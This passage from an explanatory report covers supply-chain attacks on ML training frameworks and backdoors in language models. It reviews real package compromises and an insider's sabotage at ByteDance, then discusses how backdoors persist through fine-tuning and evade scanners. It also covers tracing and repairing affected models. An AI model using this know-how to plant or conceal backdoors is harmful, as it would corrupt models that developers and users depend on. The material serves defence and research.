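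An attacker who can replace stored compiled code might be able to change the training computation without altering the installed framework or compiler. PyTorch can store compiled code in local and remote caches to avoid recompiling it. In August 2025, ezyang described plans for a "precompile" feature that would produce a program in advance for the training script to load.

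## Known attacks and what they changed

Attackers have put malicious code into widely used machine learning packages several times, mostly to steal passwords and access keys. The clearest confirmed case of interference with training itself involved an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, but the company does not appear to have said publicly which calculations he changed, if any.

### Sabotage by an intern at ByteDance

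ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024, and the case became public in October, when accusations spread on Chinese social media. Fortune (2024) described posts about a trainee who had inserted code into a group of computers with graphics processors and allegedly caused up to $10 million in damage. ByteDance responded on 19 October. According to Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, the company confirmed that an intern had interfered with model training in the commercial technology team where he worked. It called the rumours of more than 8,000 affected graphics cards and losses of millions of dollars greatly exaggerated, and denied that the interference had affected its commercial projects or its large language model.

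In November ByteDance sued him in Beijing's Haidian District People's Court. According to TechNode (2024), the company sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. It alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. News reports differ on what he attacked. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) refers to infrastructure for training large language models, which seems inconsistent with ByteDance's October statement. The company declined to comment on the lawsuit, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024). No court ruling appears to be public as of October 2026, so the details remain ByteDance's allegations.

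The most specific claims come from an anonymous post that circulated in October 2024, and no one has independently verified them. The post claimed that the intern had changed the copy of PyTorch on a training cluster, including its random seeds, optimisers and data loaders. It also accused him of stopping colleagues' runs at random, altering their models' weights and hiding remote access in checkpoints, the files that save a model partway through training. It said that the attack went on for two months and that nearly 30 employees lost almost a quarter's worth of work. It also criticised him for using social media to clear his name, which suggests that he disputed at least some of the claims.

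If the claims about PyTorch are true, this was code poisoning as defined here. Altering the optimiser is more direct than altering the loss function, as in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack, because the optimiser sets the new weights. In the one-weight example, an optimiser that added the gradient step instead of subtracting it would move *w* from 2 to 1.5, and the loss would rise from 2.5 to 5.625. The post does not explain how the intern supposedly changed the optimiser. Stopping runs would disrupt training without changing any calculation, and ByteDance's public wording could cover either stopped runs or altered calculations.

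According to the post, the intern also attended daily troubleshooting meetings and revised his code in response to what his colleagues planned to check. Fortune mentions similar posts that describe him attending meetings while "pretending to be clueless". An attacker in those meetings gets the feedback that a blind attacker lacks. Even so, comparing the cluster's PyTorch files with an official copy would have exposed edits to the source code.

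### A false dependency in PyTorch's nightly builds

In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. PyTorch's nightly builds, which let people test unreleased features, depended on a package with the same name. PyTorch kept that package on its own server but had not registered the name on PyPI. Because Python's package installer, pip, gave PyPI precedence, it installed the attacker's version.

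The PyTorch team learned of the false package at about 4:40 pm GMT on 30 December and published a warning the next day. The warning applied to anyone who had used pip to install a nightly build on Linux from 25 to 30 December. It did not give a download count. Users of the stable releases, which most people install, were unaffected.

The package contained a program that collected the computer's name, the user's name and the environment variables, where developers often keep passwords. It also read the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the home directory. It sent all of this out in encrypted DNS queries, requests that computers normally use to look up internet addresses. The program ran only if the user's code imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed the package will have had no data stolen.

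PyTorch's compiler relies on Triton, the component the attacker targeted, so a tampered copy could in principle have changed the calculations in a compiled training run. PyTorch reported only data theft and did not mention any change to the compiler. The project later renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder under the new name on PyPI so that no one could repeat the attack.

### Malicious releases of training libraries

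On 30 April 2026, an attacker uploaded malicious versions of `lightning`, the main package of PyTorch Lightning, to PyPI. PyTorch Lightning is a popular library that supplies ready-made training loops for PyTorch. The torchtriton attacker had used an unclaimed name, but these versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, appeared under the established package's real name. PyPI quarantined both within hours, which stopped further installations.

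Costa's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, a 2026 analysis for the security company Safety, reconstructs the attack from the files. As soon as a program imported Lightning, a hidden process downloaded a JavaScript runtime and used it to run an 11-megabyte script. The script looked for credentials for cloud services, GitHub (the site where most open-source projects keep their code) and npm (the main registry of JavaScript packages). Version 2.6.3 appeared about an hour after 2.6.2 and no longer printed debugging messages. Costa takes this as a sign that a person was refining the attack by hand.

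The attacker apparently held valid publishing credentials and bypassed Lightning's normal release process. Neither version had a matching release on GitHub, which would have given anyone who checked before installing a reason to stop. The uploads also came from a machine with a different version of Python. The normal process publishes three related packages within seconds, but only `lightning` received the new versions. Either the stolen credential worked only for that package, or the attacker chose it because it would reach the most people.

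Costa's comparison with the previous clean release is the most direct evidence on whether the attacker also altered training. The credential stealer accounted for two new files and small changes to two existing ones. Another 28 files differed, including some of the library's internal training code. Costa judged these differences to be three months of ordinary development that the attacker had copied from the project's public development branch. That is probably right, but the article does not describe a line-by-line comparison of the 28 files with that branch. Such a comparison would settle the matter, since altering a loss calculation takes only a few lines of code.

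The Lightning packages have more than 11 million downloads a month according to Costa, or roughly 15,000 an hour. It is unknown how many people the attack reached, but it was probably far fewer than 15,000 an hour, since many downloads come from automated systems that reinstall a fixed older version.

Sources differ on which package was affected. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reproduces Lightning's advisory but lists the affected package as `pytorch-lightning`. Costa found that this sister package never had a version 2.6.2 or 2.6.3. A company that searched its records for only one of the two names could reach the wrong conclusion about whether it was exposed. The advisory, last updated on 12 May, described the cause as still under investigation.

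The attacker may also have controlled one of the project's GitHub accounts. After a user reported the hidden code on GitHub, a security researcher opened a second report to draw attention to it. An account linked to the project closed that report within about a minute and posted a meme telling developers to be silent. The maintainers therefore could not rely on their usual channel to warn users.

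In December 2024, attackers compromised the automated build process of Ultralytics, whose package trains and runs YOLO, a popular family of object detectors. Versions 8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 contained a program that mined cryptocurrency on the user's machine, which slows the machine but does not change the gradients. Machines that train models are attractive for mining because they often have powerful processors.

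### Two attacks on LiteLLM

In 2026, attackers twice compromised LiteLLM, a Python package that connects applications to language models from different companies. Altering LiteLLM would not change an ordinary training run, because it is not a training framework, but the compromises show how attackers reach packages that AI developers install alongside their training software.

Costa dates the first compromise to 24 March and places it in a series of attacks that ended with Lightning five weeks later. The series also hit security scanners, a password manager's command-line tool and business software. In each case, the attackers targeted the credentials that maintainers use to publish software rather than adding code to a project's main public branch. Their code ran automatically when someone installed or imported the package, and some of it used the victim's own credentials to infect further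 packages. A group calling itself TeamPCP claimed responsibility, but Costa notes that the claim is unverified.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives a timeline of the October attack based on LiteLLM's own investigation. On 27 May the developers accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to a service that runs their AI agents. They noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the service and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token gave him control of all the organisation's repositories, and he used that control to steal tokens from two engineers.

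LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. That week it had relaxed the rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. On 21 October the attacker changed the release system to take its code from a lookalike repository. He then started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

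| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:39–11:40 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Ready-to-run copies appear on two other distribution sites |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM removes or replaces the copies on Docker Hub |

The malicious release was available on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes. It stole credentials and installed a program that gave the attacker continued access to the machine. Unlike the Lightning releases, it came from the project's own release system, so checking only which system built the package might not have caught it.

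### Taking over PyTorch's build system

The people who attacked Lightning and LiteLLM could have published any code, including altered training code in Lightning's case. In 2023, the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan took over part of PyTorch's build system and reported the weakness to Meta, the company that created PyTorch. Their account, published in January 2024, showed that PyTorch had been open to the same kind of attack.

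Security researchers started as outside contributors to PyTorch and gained control of machines that the project used to build and test its code. From those machines they obtained credentials that an attacker could have used to upload altered releases without code review. Those releases could have reached users of the stable versions, whom the false torchtriton package did not affect. The researchers stopped there and did not distribute any malicious code.

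### Malware that falsified engineering calculations

None of the package attackers is known to have falsified a calculation, but earlier malware did so outside machine learning. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes malware from 2005 that made engineering software produce wrong results by changing the software's instructions in memory as the computer read them from disk. Most of the malware's 101 rules for finding and replacing instructions dealt with ordinary control of the program, but one inserted a mathematical routine that rescaled values in three internal lists.

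SentinelOne could only suggest which programs the malware targeted. The security company Symantec then identified two of them, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. In *Fast16*, also from 2026, Symantec concludes that the attackers wanted to corrupt simulations of nuclear weapons. The malware acted only when the software was simulating high explosives and the density of the simulated material exceeded 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only under extreme compression. An engineer simulating a car crash with the same infected program would have got correct results. Much like the trigger of a backdoored model, this condition kept the fault hidden during ordinary use.

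The errors also grew gradually. One of the malware's routines for LS-DYNA left the calculated pressure unchanged at a density of 30, then reduced it steadily as the density rose, so that it would reach 1% of its true value at 60. If the reduction was linear, the reported pressure at a density of 33 would be about 90% of the true figure. The physicist David Albright, interviewed in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, thought that engineers would probably not notice a reduction of 1% to 5%, and that they would conclude their design had failed and waste time trying to correct it.

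Engineers who distrust a result often repeat the calculation on another computer. The malware copied itself to other machines on the same network, so the second computer was likely to give the same wrong answer. It did not spread beyond the network, and it did not install itself on computers that had any of 18 security products. Repeating a calculation or a training run therefore exposes this kind of tampering only if the second machine is not infected.

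Despite these precautions, the victims may have noticed that something was wrong. Symantec found that the attackers added support for an older version of the simulation software after supporting a newer one. The engineers may have gone back to the old version because they blamed the new one for the strange results. Symantec also notes that changing one value without changing those that depend on it could leave inconsistencies that an expert would see. It is unknown whether the engineers ever discovered the malware.

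Someone uploaded a sample of the malware in October 2017 to VirusTotal, a site that checks files with many antivirus programs. A SentinelOne researcher found the sample in 2019, but the company did not publish an explanation until April 2026, more than twenty years after the malware was created. Even then, only one antivirus program on the site flagged the main file, and with limited confidence.

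Nuclear experts told Zero Day that the target was Iran's nuclear weapons programme. The article also cites evidence that the United States, Israel or another ally probably created the malware. The article disputes SentinelOne's claim that the malware came at least five years before Stuxnet, the better-known program that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Stuxnet was already in development in 2005, so the two probably date from the same period.

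A similar attack on training would be easier in some respects. PyTorch's source code is public, whereas fast16's developers had to understand specialised commercial software without public source code. They supported up to ten versions of it, apparently following their victims' upgrades over several years. Engineers can also use physical theory to predict roughly what an explosion should do, but someone training a new model has no comparable way to predict its loss to within a few per cent. Adding a backdoor would be harder than what fast16 did, because the attacker has to make a model learn a particular behaviour while still doing its normal job, and fast16 only had to report false numbers.

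### What the attackers wanted

| Case | Route in | Time exposed | Payload | Were calculations altered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | Insider's access | June and July, as alleged | Interference with training runs | Claimed anonymously, not verified |
| torchtriton, 2022 | Unclaimed package name | Up to six days | Theft of keys and files | None reported |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Automated build process | Parts of several days | Cryptocurrency mining | None reported |
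| Lightning, 2026 | Probably stolen publishing credentials | Hours | Theft of credentials | None found |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Leaked key, then stolen tokens | About 1¾ hours on PyPI | Theft of credentials, continued access | Not a training framework |
| Fast16, from 2005 | Malware that spread within a network | Unknown | False simulation results | Yes, in engineering software |

In these cases, the outsiders who compromised AI packages wanted credentials or computing power, and the person who interfered with training was an insider. One plausible reason is that a stolen cloud password is useful immediately, whatever the victim is working on, while a backdoor is useful only if the victim trains a suitable model, deploys it and lets the attacker's trigger reach it. Another is that an insider who resents his colleagues may care about their models in particular and can see the damage.

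However, the pattern is based on very few cases and only one insider. Fast16 does not fit it, because its developers were probably outsiders who spent years working to falsify calculations. A government with a strategic aim may accept costs and delays that would deter a thief.

Credential theft can also lead to an attack on training. In the 2026 series, attackers used maintainers' stolen publishing tokens to release more credential stealers, but the same tokens would have let them release an altered loss function. Investigators who find only a credential stealer therefore cannot be sure how the stolen tokens will be used.

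### Why the lack of known cases is weak evidence

No public report describes an outsider who altered a shared training framework to change what other people's models learned. Such an attack could have gone unnoticed, because it can be harder to detect than the known package attacks. Those attacks started new processes, contacted outside servers or used large amounts of computing power, all of which security companies routinely look for. A researcher reported the October LiteLLM release within half an hour. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind attack on the loss function, by contrast, makes no outside contact during training and can leave the model's ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

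A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that ten covert alterations have taken place and an 80% chance that none have. If each alteration had a 50% chance of being discovered, all ten would stay hidden about 0.1% of the time, so the lack of known cases would almost rule them out. If each had a 5% chance, all ten would stay hidden about 60% of the time, so the lack of known cases should lower the person's estimate only to about 13%.

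The chance of discovery is unknown, but two examples suggest it could be low. The gradient accumulation error in Hugging Face's library gave many users a wrong loss "for some time", although no one was trying to hide it. Fast16 went two decades without a public explanation. The alleged sabotage at ByteDance was discovered sooner, but runs were failing and colleagues were already looking for a cause. A change that made their models slightly worse without breaking their runs would have given them much less reason to investigate.

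There are reasons to think covert attacks on shared frameworks are rare. Few criminals have an obvious way to profit from a backdoor in an unknown company's model, and those who can publish a malicious release have so far preferred to steal credentials. A change to public source code also stays in the project's history, where anyone can find it years later. These reasons apply less to a government or to an insider whose changes never enter a public repository.

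## Which models an alteration affects, and how to trace and repair them

An altered framework changes a model only if the training run used the altered version, called the altered function and had data that suit the attack. Most users' models will not meet all three conditions. But the fault can spread from an affected model to other models, including those of developers who never installed the altered framework.

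### An estimate of the reach

A malicious release of a popular library may backdoor only a small fraction of the models trained while it is available. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that people carry out 100,000 training runs in that period. Only 2% of the runs use the malicious release, because most users have pinned an older version or have not updated yet. Of these 2,000 runs, 30% call the altered loss function, and the backdoor takes hold in 80% of those, or 480 runs.

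100,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 480

The alteration therefore affects 480 models. Counting every run that used any version of the library would overestimate that number about 200-fold, and counting only the runs on the malicious release would still overestimate it about fourfold.

The multiplication is valid only if each percentage describes the runs left after the previous step. If people installed the new release because it advertised an improvement to that loss function, 90% of them might call it, and the total would be 1,440.

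The first percentage, the share of runs that use an altered version, probably varies most from attack to attack. PyPI quarantined the malicious Lightning releases within hours, but a change that gets through code review could stay in every later version for years. If the share eventually reached 60%, the same calculation would give 14,400 models.

The 80% figure is the least certain. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's success rates are the share of triggered inputs on which the attack works within one model, and no one appears to have measured the share of strangers' training runs in which a blind attack would succeed.

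### Models built on an affected model

Developers often start from a model that someone else has trained. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu et al., 2026) reports that the coding-tool company Cursor built its Composer 2 on an open model called Kimi K2.5. If the owners of the 480 affected models published 48 of them, and other people fine-tuned each of those 20 times, there would be another 960 models to check. In practice the descendants would be spread much less evenly, since most published models have few and a handful have thousands.

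Whether a descendant keeps the backdoor depends on how strong the backdoor was and what the new training does to it. Zhan and colleagues tested this with three models that write software. The trigger was a particular code comment, which made the model issue a command to upload a file of passwords to the attacker. The backdoor worked every time at first. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would, first on 5,000 examples of good work and then with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked afterwards, in its ordinary form and in a version the researchers had strengthened before this training.

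| Model size (weights) | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the repair, and reinforcement learning added almost nothing. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance. The models never issued the malicious command on 100 matching inputs without the trigger. The result for the largest model needs some caution, because planting the backdoor had cut the share of software problems it could solve from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that a developer who knew the original model would have noticed.

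These percentages measure how often the trigger works within one model, not the share of the 960 descendants that would be backdoored. All 960 might be backdoored, but with a less reliable trigger. An attacker who can keep trying is still likely to succeed. At a success rate of 7%, at least one of 50 independent attempts would work about 97% of the time.

The effect of ordinary fine-tuning follows from the same dot product that governs the blind attack's coefficients. A small step on clean data changes the backdoor loss by approximately

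−(learning rate) × (clean gradient · backdoor gradient)

If the clean gradient is (3, 1) and the backdoor gradient is (−1, 2), their dot product is −1, so one step of training on clean data at a learning rate of 0.01 raises the backdoor loss by about 0.01 and slightly weakens the backdoor. If the backdoor gradient were (−1, 4), the dot product would be +1, and the same step would strengthen the backdoor.

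In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) used this relationship to choose trigger words that survive fine-tuning. They measured the alignment of the two gradients on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A standard backdoor scored 0.20, and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean film reviews. A backdoor with a specially chosen trigger scored 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%. Over several rounds of fine-tuning on different tasks, earlier kinds of backdoor lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness, while the specially built backdoor kept more than 99%.

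In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor partly survived fine-tuning. The length of the input triggers it, and the model then reveals its confidential instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news stories, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted news almost as accurately as one fine-tuned from a clean start (91.55% against 91.68%), so its accuracy would have given its new owner no reason to suspect a backdoor.

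The results for ordinary backdoors probably apply better to code poisoning, because both ways of making a backdoor last required the attacker to work on the model before releasing it, and a blind attacker never has access to the model.

### How far accidental errors have spread

No one has measured how widely a deliberate alteration affects models, but several accidental ones are documented. The gradient accumulation error in Hugging Face's library is a good test of whether a framework fault affects everyone, because *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), from the fine-tuning software company Unsloth, called the error universal and said that it harmed "everyone's training".

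Suppose the framework splits a batch into *G* pieces, and piece *i* has a total loss of *L*ᵢ over *m*ᵢ tokens. The correct and incorrect formulas are

correct loss = (*L*₁ + … + *L*_G) / (*m*₁ + … + *m*_G)

incorrect loss = (*L*₁/*m*₁ + … + *L*_G/*m*_G) / *G*

The two formulas give the same answer if every piece has the same number of tokens, so the error affected only runs that split their batches into pieces of unequal length. It usually does not affect the pretraining of large language models, because developers pack the text into pieces of equal length, but it does affect fine-tuning on questions and answers.

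The incorrect loss can be too low if a short piece contains easy text. For example, if one piece has a total loss of 5 over 10 tokens and another has a total loss of 90 over 90 tokens, the correct value is 0.95 and the incorrect one is 0.75. Unsloth also argued that the incorrect loss is always too high, but its derivation assumes that every piece has the same total loss.

The company measured the effect on a small set of added weights. It trained them with and without splitting the batch and calculated the distance between the two results, which should have been close to zero. The distance was 0.0196 when the batch was split into the fewest pieces and 0.0286 when it was split into the most. The company attributed only 0.0068 to ordinary rounding. These results show that the error changed what models learned, but not that it made them noticeably worse.

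The error was widespread by the time Hugging Face corrected it in October 2024, and Unsloth traces the first report to 2021. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024), by Hugging Face team member muellerzr, explains that the same mistake arises when several chips share a batch, because no chip has the others' token counts. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of an open language model, describes a problem that the developers traced largely to the same averaging. They switched to summing the losses instead.

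Correcting Hugging Face's library did not remove the averaging error from other training libraries. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports the error in three more. Verl fixed it in November 2025, but OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory still had it when the researchers wrote the paper, which was released in April 2026. Searching only for models trained with old versions of Hugging Face's library would have missed the affected models trained with the other three.

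The same study found a more damaging error in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models with limited memory. A change in September 2024 caused the optimiser to receive the gradient from only the first piece of each split batch under certain settings. In the one-weight example from the start, with each example in its own piece, the first piece contributes −1 to the gradient and the second −4. The optimiser would receive −1 instead of −5 and move *w* from 2 to 2.1 instead of 2.5. The weight would still approach 3, but more slowly, so training would appear to work.

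The DeepSpeed error occurred only when the user chose one of two memory-saving modes, moved the optimiser to the CPU and split the batch. It still affected users of TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, which all build on DeepSpeed. Limozin and colleagues trained a model for mathematics with each error corrected in turn and averaged its scores on six tests.

| Software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both errors | 48.3 |
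| Averaging error corrected | 49.1 |
| Optimiser error corrected | 53.4 |
| Both corrected | 54.0 |
| verl, an independent library | 53.8 |

The errors also distorted published research. Several papers claimed that new training methods beat the standard one, but their authors had trained the standard models with faulty software and the new ones with verl, which does not use DeepSpeed. With the errors corrected, the standard method scored 57.0 on a set of mathematics tests, and the best competing method scored 53.2. One of the papers had copied its comparison scores from another, so the errors affected its conclusions even though its authors may never have run the faulty code.

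*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) covers a broader sample of 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, the part of TensorFlow that most users work with directly. It reports 77 reproducible errors that caused no crash or message. About 30% were wrong calculations, and just over half of these belonged to the most serious of the study's four levels, where the model's results change completely. Another 13% occurred when saving or reloading a model. In one of these, a model's accuracy dropped from 100% to 50% after its owner saved and reloaded it.

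Many of the 77 errors occurred only in unusual circumstances. One let the optimiser keep changing the weights after the learning rate was set to zero, but only if the program had supplied the learning rate as a variable and changed it later. Another miscalculated the reported loss only when the last batch was smaller than the rest, and did not affect the gradients. More than 111,000 projects on GitHub used TensorFlow at the time, but the study has no count of how many each error affected. It also includes only errors that someone noticed, reported and fixed.

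Accidental bugs are imperfect evidence about attacks. Bugs tend to survive in rarely used code, whereas an attacker can choose a function that nearly everyone calls. But an attacker also has to make the model learn something specific, which is harder than making it learn badly.

### Tracing the affected models

An investigation usually starts from a known alteration, such as a malicious release that a security company has reported. Anyone who owns several models then has to work out which ones the alteration affected. This requires records that are easy to keep during training but often impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

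| Record for each run | Question it answers | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version of every installed package | Could the run have used the malicious release? | Does not reveal edits to an installed copy |
| Hash of every installed file | Did the run use the altered file? | Unreliable if the compromised machine produced it |
| Training script and settings | Did the run call the altered function? | Developers rarely publish it in full |
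| Hash of the starting weights and of the finished model | Which models descend from an affected one? | Breaks if anyone in the chain recorded only a name |

Version numbers are enough to trace a malicious public release, provided the records include the exact package name. They would not help with an edit like the one alleged at ByteDance, where the cluster's copy of PyTorch would still have reported its official version. Hashes would help, because a hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file gives a different one. But someone would need to have stored the hashes on another machine at the time of the run, since hashing the files later shows only what is installed then.

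To find the affected models, the owner starts with the runs that used the altered files and called the altered function, then traces every model fine-tuned from the results. The owner also has to check where each model's starting weights came from, because a model trained on clean software may have started from someone else's affected weights. A name such as "our support model, version 3" is not enough to identify the weights, since people replace files without changing names.

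Without records of how a model was trained, its owner may never be able to confirm whether an alteration affected it. Limozin and colleagues had to assume that two of the research projects they examined had run into the DeepSpeed error, because one had not released its settings and the other had not described its set-up in detail. An owner in the same position should treat a model as affected until there is evidence that it is not.

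Records can show that a run used the altered code, but not whether the resulting model has the backdoor. In the invented example, records would narrow 100,000 runs to 600, of which 480 produced backdoored models. If investigators have the malicious code, they can identify those 480 by testing, because the code contains the rule that creates the trigger. They can add the trigger to ordinary inputs and see how each of the 600 models responds. This is much easier than searching for an unknown backdoor, which is a good reason to keep a copy of the altered files before deleting them from every machine.

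### Why a clean update does not repair a trained model

Updating the framework protects future training runs but does not repair finished models. A finished model is a file of numbers, and the update does not change that file. If the doubled answers in the one-weight example pushed *w* to 6, *w* will still be 6 after the update.

Further training with the corrected framework would soon bring *w* back to 3, because every example in the data contradicts the wrong value. A backdoor is harder to remove this way, because the clean data contain few or no inputs with the trigger and so provide little or no direct correction of the model's response to it. The backdoor weakens only as a side effect of other changes to the weights, as in the experiments by Zhan and colleagues.

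### Searching a finished model for an unknown backdoor

An investigator who doesn't have the malicious code can examine only the model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind attack evaded every detector they tested. Researchers have since built better scanners, but have also proved that some backdoors can evade any practical scanner.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a backdoor can be undetectable, in two main results that rest on different assumptions. In the first, the investigator can send inputs to the model but cannot see inside it. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If it does, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. Finding an input on which the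 two models differ would amount to forging a signature, so if secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe, no feasible amount of testing will expose the backdoor. Someone who can read the model's structure might still notice the added component.

The second part covers an investigator who has the complete model and its training data. It applies to a simple yes-or-no classifier that computes the cosines of many random combinations of the input and trains only the final layer, which computes their weighted sum. The attacker draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution but otherwise follows the training procedure. A secret change to the input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, this changes the sign of every term and of the total, which reverses the answer.

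An investigator could distinguish the tampered random numbers from genuine ones only by solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Researchers believe no efficient method can solve it, though no one has proved this. The paper has a similar result for another simple network, based on a different unproved assumption. Neither result covers a modern language model, in which training adjusts every layer. The proof also covers only an investigator who examines the finished model and its data. If the developer recorded the seed, an auditor with clean software could regenerate the random numbers and see that they do not match.

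Practical scanners look for traces that ordinary backdoors happen to leave. Microsoft announced one for open-weight language models in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026). The Hacker News reported that it relies on three signals in a model's behaviour and that Microsoft claims a low rate of false alarms. The scanner lets the suspect model generate text freely, because it may repeat parts of the poisoned examples it has memorised.

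*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that idea on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. If the true rate were one in 512, a sample of this size would contain no such text about 37% of the time. The experiment covered one backdoor and only the first stage of Microsoft's method, so it gives reason to doubt the idea but does not refute it.

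*ToxScreen* (2026) is a broader test that covers roughly 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. One approach, which ranks many candidate phrases by how often each produces the harmful behaviour, found the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Three methods that use gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one. They produced strings that make almost any model misbehave. Ranking can succeed only if the trigger is among the candidates and the investigator knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for.

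It may also be possible to find a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) identified part of the trigger phrase from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors it tested, in two small language models. When the attacker had adapted to the method, the method found no triggers in 16 models, and the backdoors were just as effective. Any scanner's results on backdoors not designed to evade it should therefore be treated with caution.

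Some scanners compare a suspect model with a clean one. *BackFlush* (2026) relies on the observation that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. It measures both models' loss on a made-up backdoor and flags the suspect model if its loss is lower by more than a set amount. After an attack on a framework, a clean model may be hard to find, since the owner may have trained their other models with the same framework.

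False alarms are a serious problem when backdoors are rare. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner examined 22 models and labelled four of the five backdoored ones, and no clean ones, "backdoored". It labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so that label did not help users tell backdoored models from clean ones.

*TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes a scanner that detects backdoors in small add-ons for image-generating models. In a test on 840 backdoored and 840 clean add-ons, it caught 96.55% of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the clean ones. The table applies these rates to the invented example, as if the scanner worked equally well on every kind of model.

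| Models scanned | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models that are backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 463 | 10,897 | 4% |
| The 600 identified by tracing | 463 | 13 | 97% |

The scanner is very informative after tracing but nearly useless on the whole population. It misses 17 backdoored models in both cases, so a clean result does not prove that a model is safe.

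### Fine-tuning or retraining

The repair that takes the least compute is to fine-tune an affected model on clean data. The experiments above show that this weakens most backdoors but does not reliably remove them. Zhan and colleagues trained their 7-billion-weight model on clean data for longer than planned, which weakened the backdoor further but did not eliminate it. An owner who does not know the trigger also cannot measure how much of the backdoor remains.

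Knowing the trigger should make fine-tuning more effective. The owner can add the trigger to some training examples and pair them with the correct answers, so that the gradient directly opposes the backdoor. The owner can then test whether the trigger still works. This method addresses only the triggers that investigators have found, and altered code can plant more than one.

Retraining from a clean point avoids the problem because the altered calculation never affects the new weights. The owner has to start from scratch or from a checkpoint saved before the altered software was in use. Suppose a 60-day run picked up the altered version on day 45. With a checkpoint from day 44, the owner repeats 16 days of training. The installation date is a safer guide than the date when something looked wrong. A checkpoint from day 50 might also be clean, since Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack can wait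 until the model has nearly finished learning, but only someone who has read the malicious code could know that.

The DeepSpeed case supports retraining, at least for accidental faults. Retraining with corrected software brought the scores up to those of the independent library. Further training of the faulty model did not make up the difference. When Limozin and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to both models, the correctly trained one scored higher both before and after.

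The work needed for a repair depends mainly on the stage of training at which the fault entered. If a company fine-tuned a clean public model with altered software, it can repeat the fine-tuning from the public model, which may take hours. If the public model itself is affected, its developer may have to repeat weeks of training on thousands of chips, and everyone who built on it then has to repeat their fine-tuning on the new version. Few small companies could afford to retrain the public model themselves, so they would have to switch to a different base model or accept the remaining risk.

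Retraining a model cannot undo a leak of its training data. If altered code made the model memorise passwords or patient records and the owner has released the model, other people may hold copies that retraining won't change. The owner can withdraw the model and change the passwords, but the patient records stay exposed.

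## Checking that the installed framework is the genuine one

Repairing an affected model can take weeks of computing, so it is better to catch an altered framework before training starts. A developer proposes a change to the framework, someone reviews it, a build system turns the source code into installable files, a registry distributes the files, and a user installs them and starts a run. Most available checks compare the code at one of these steps with the code at an earlier one. They can show that nobody swapped the code between those steps, but not that its calculations are right.

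### Hashes and signatures

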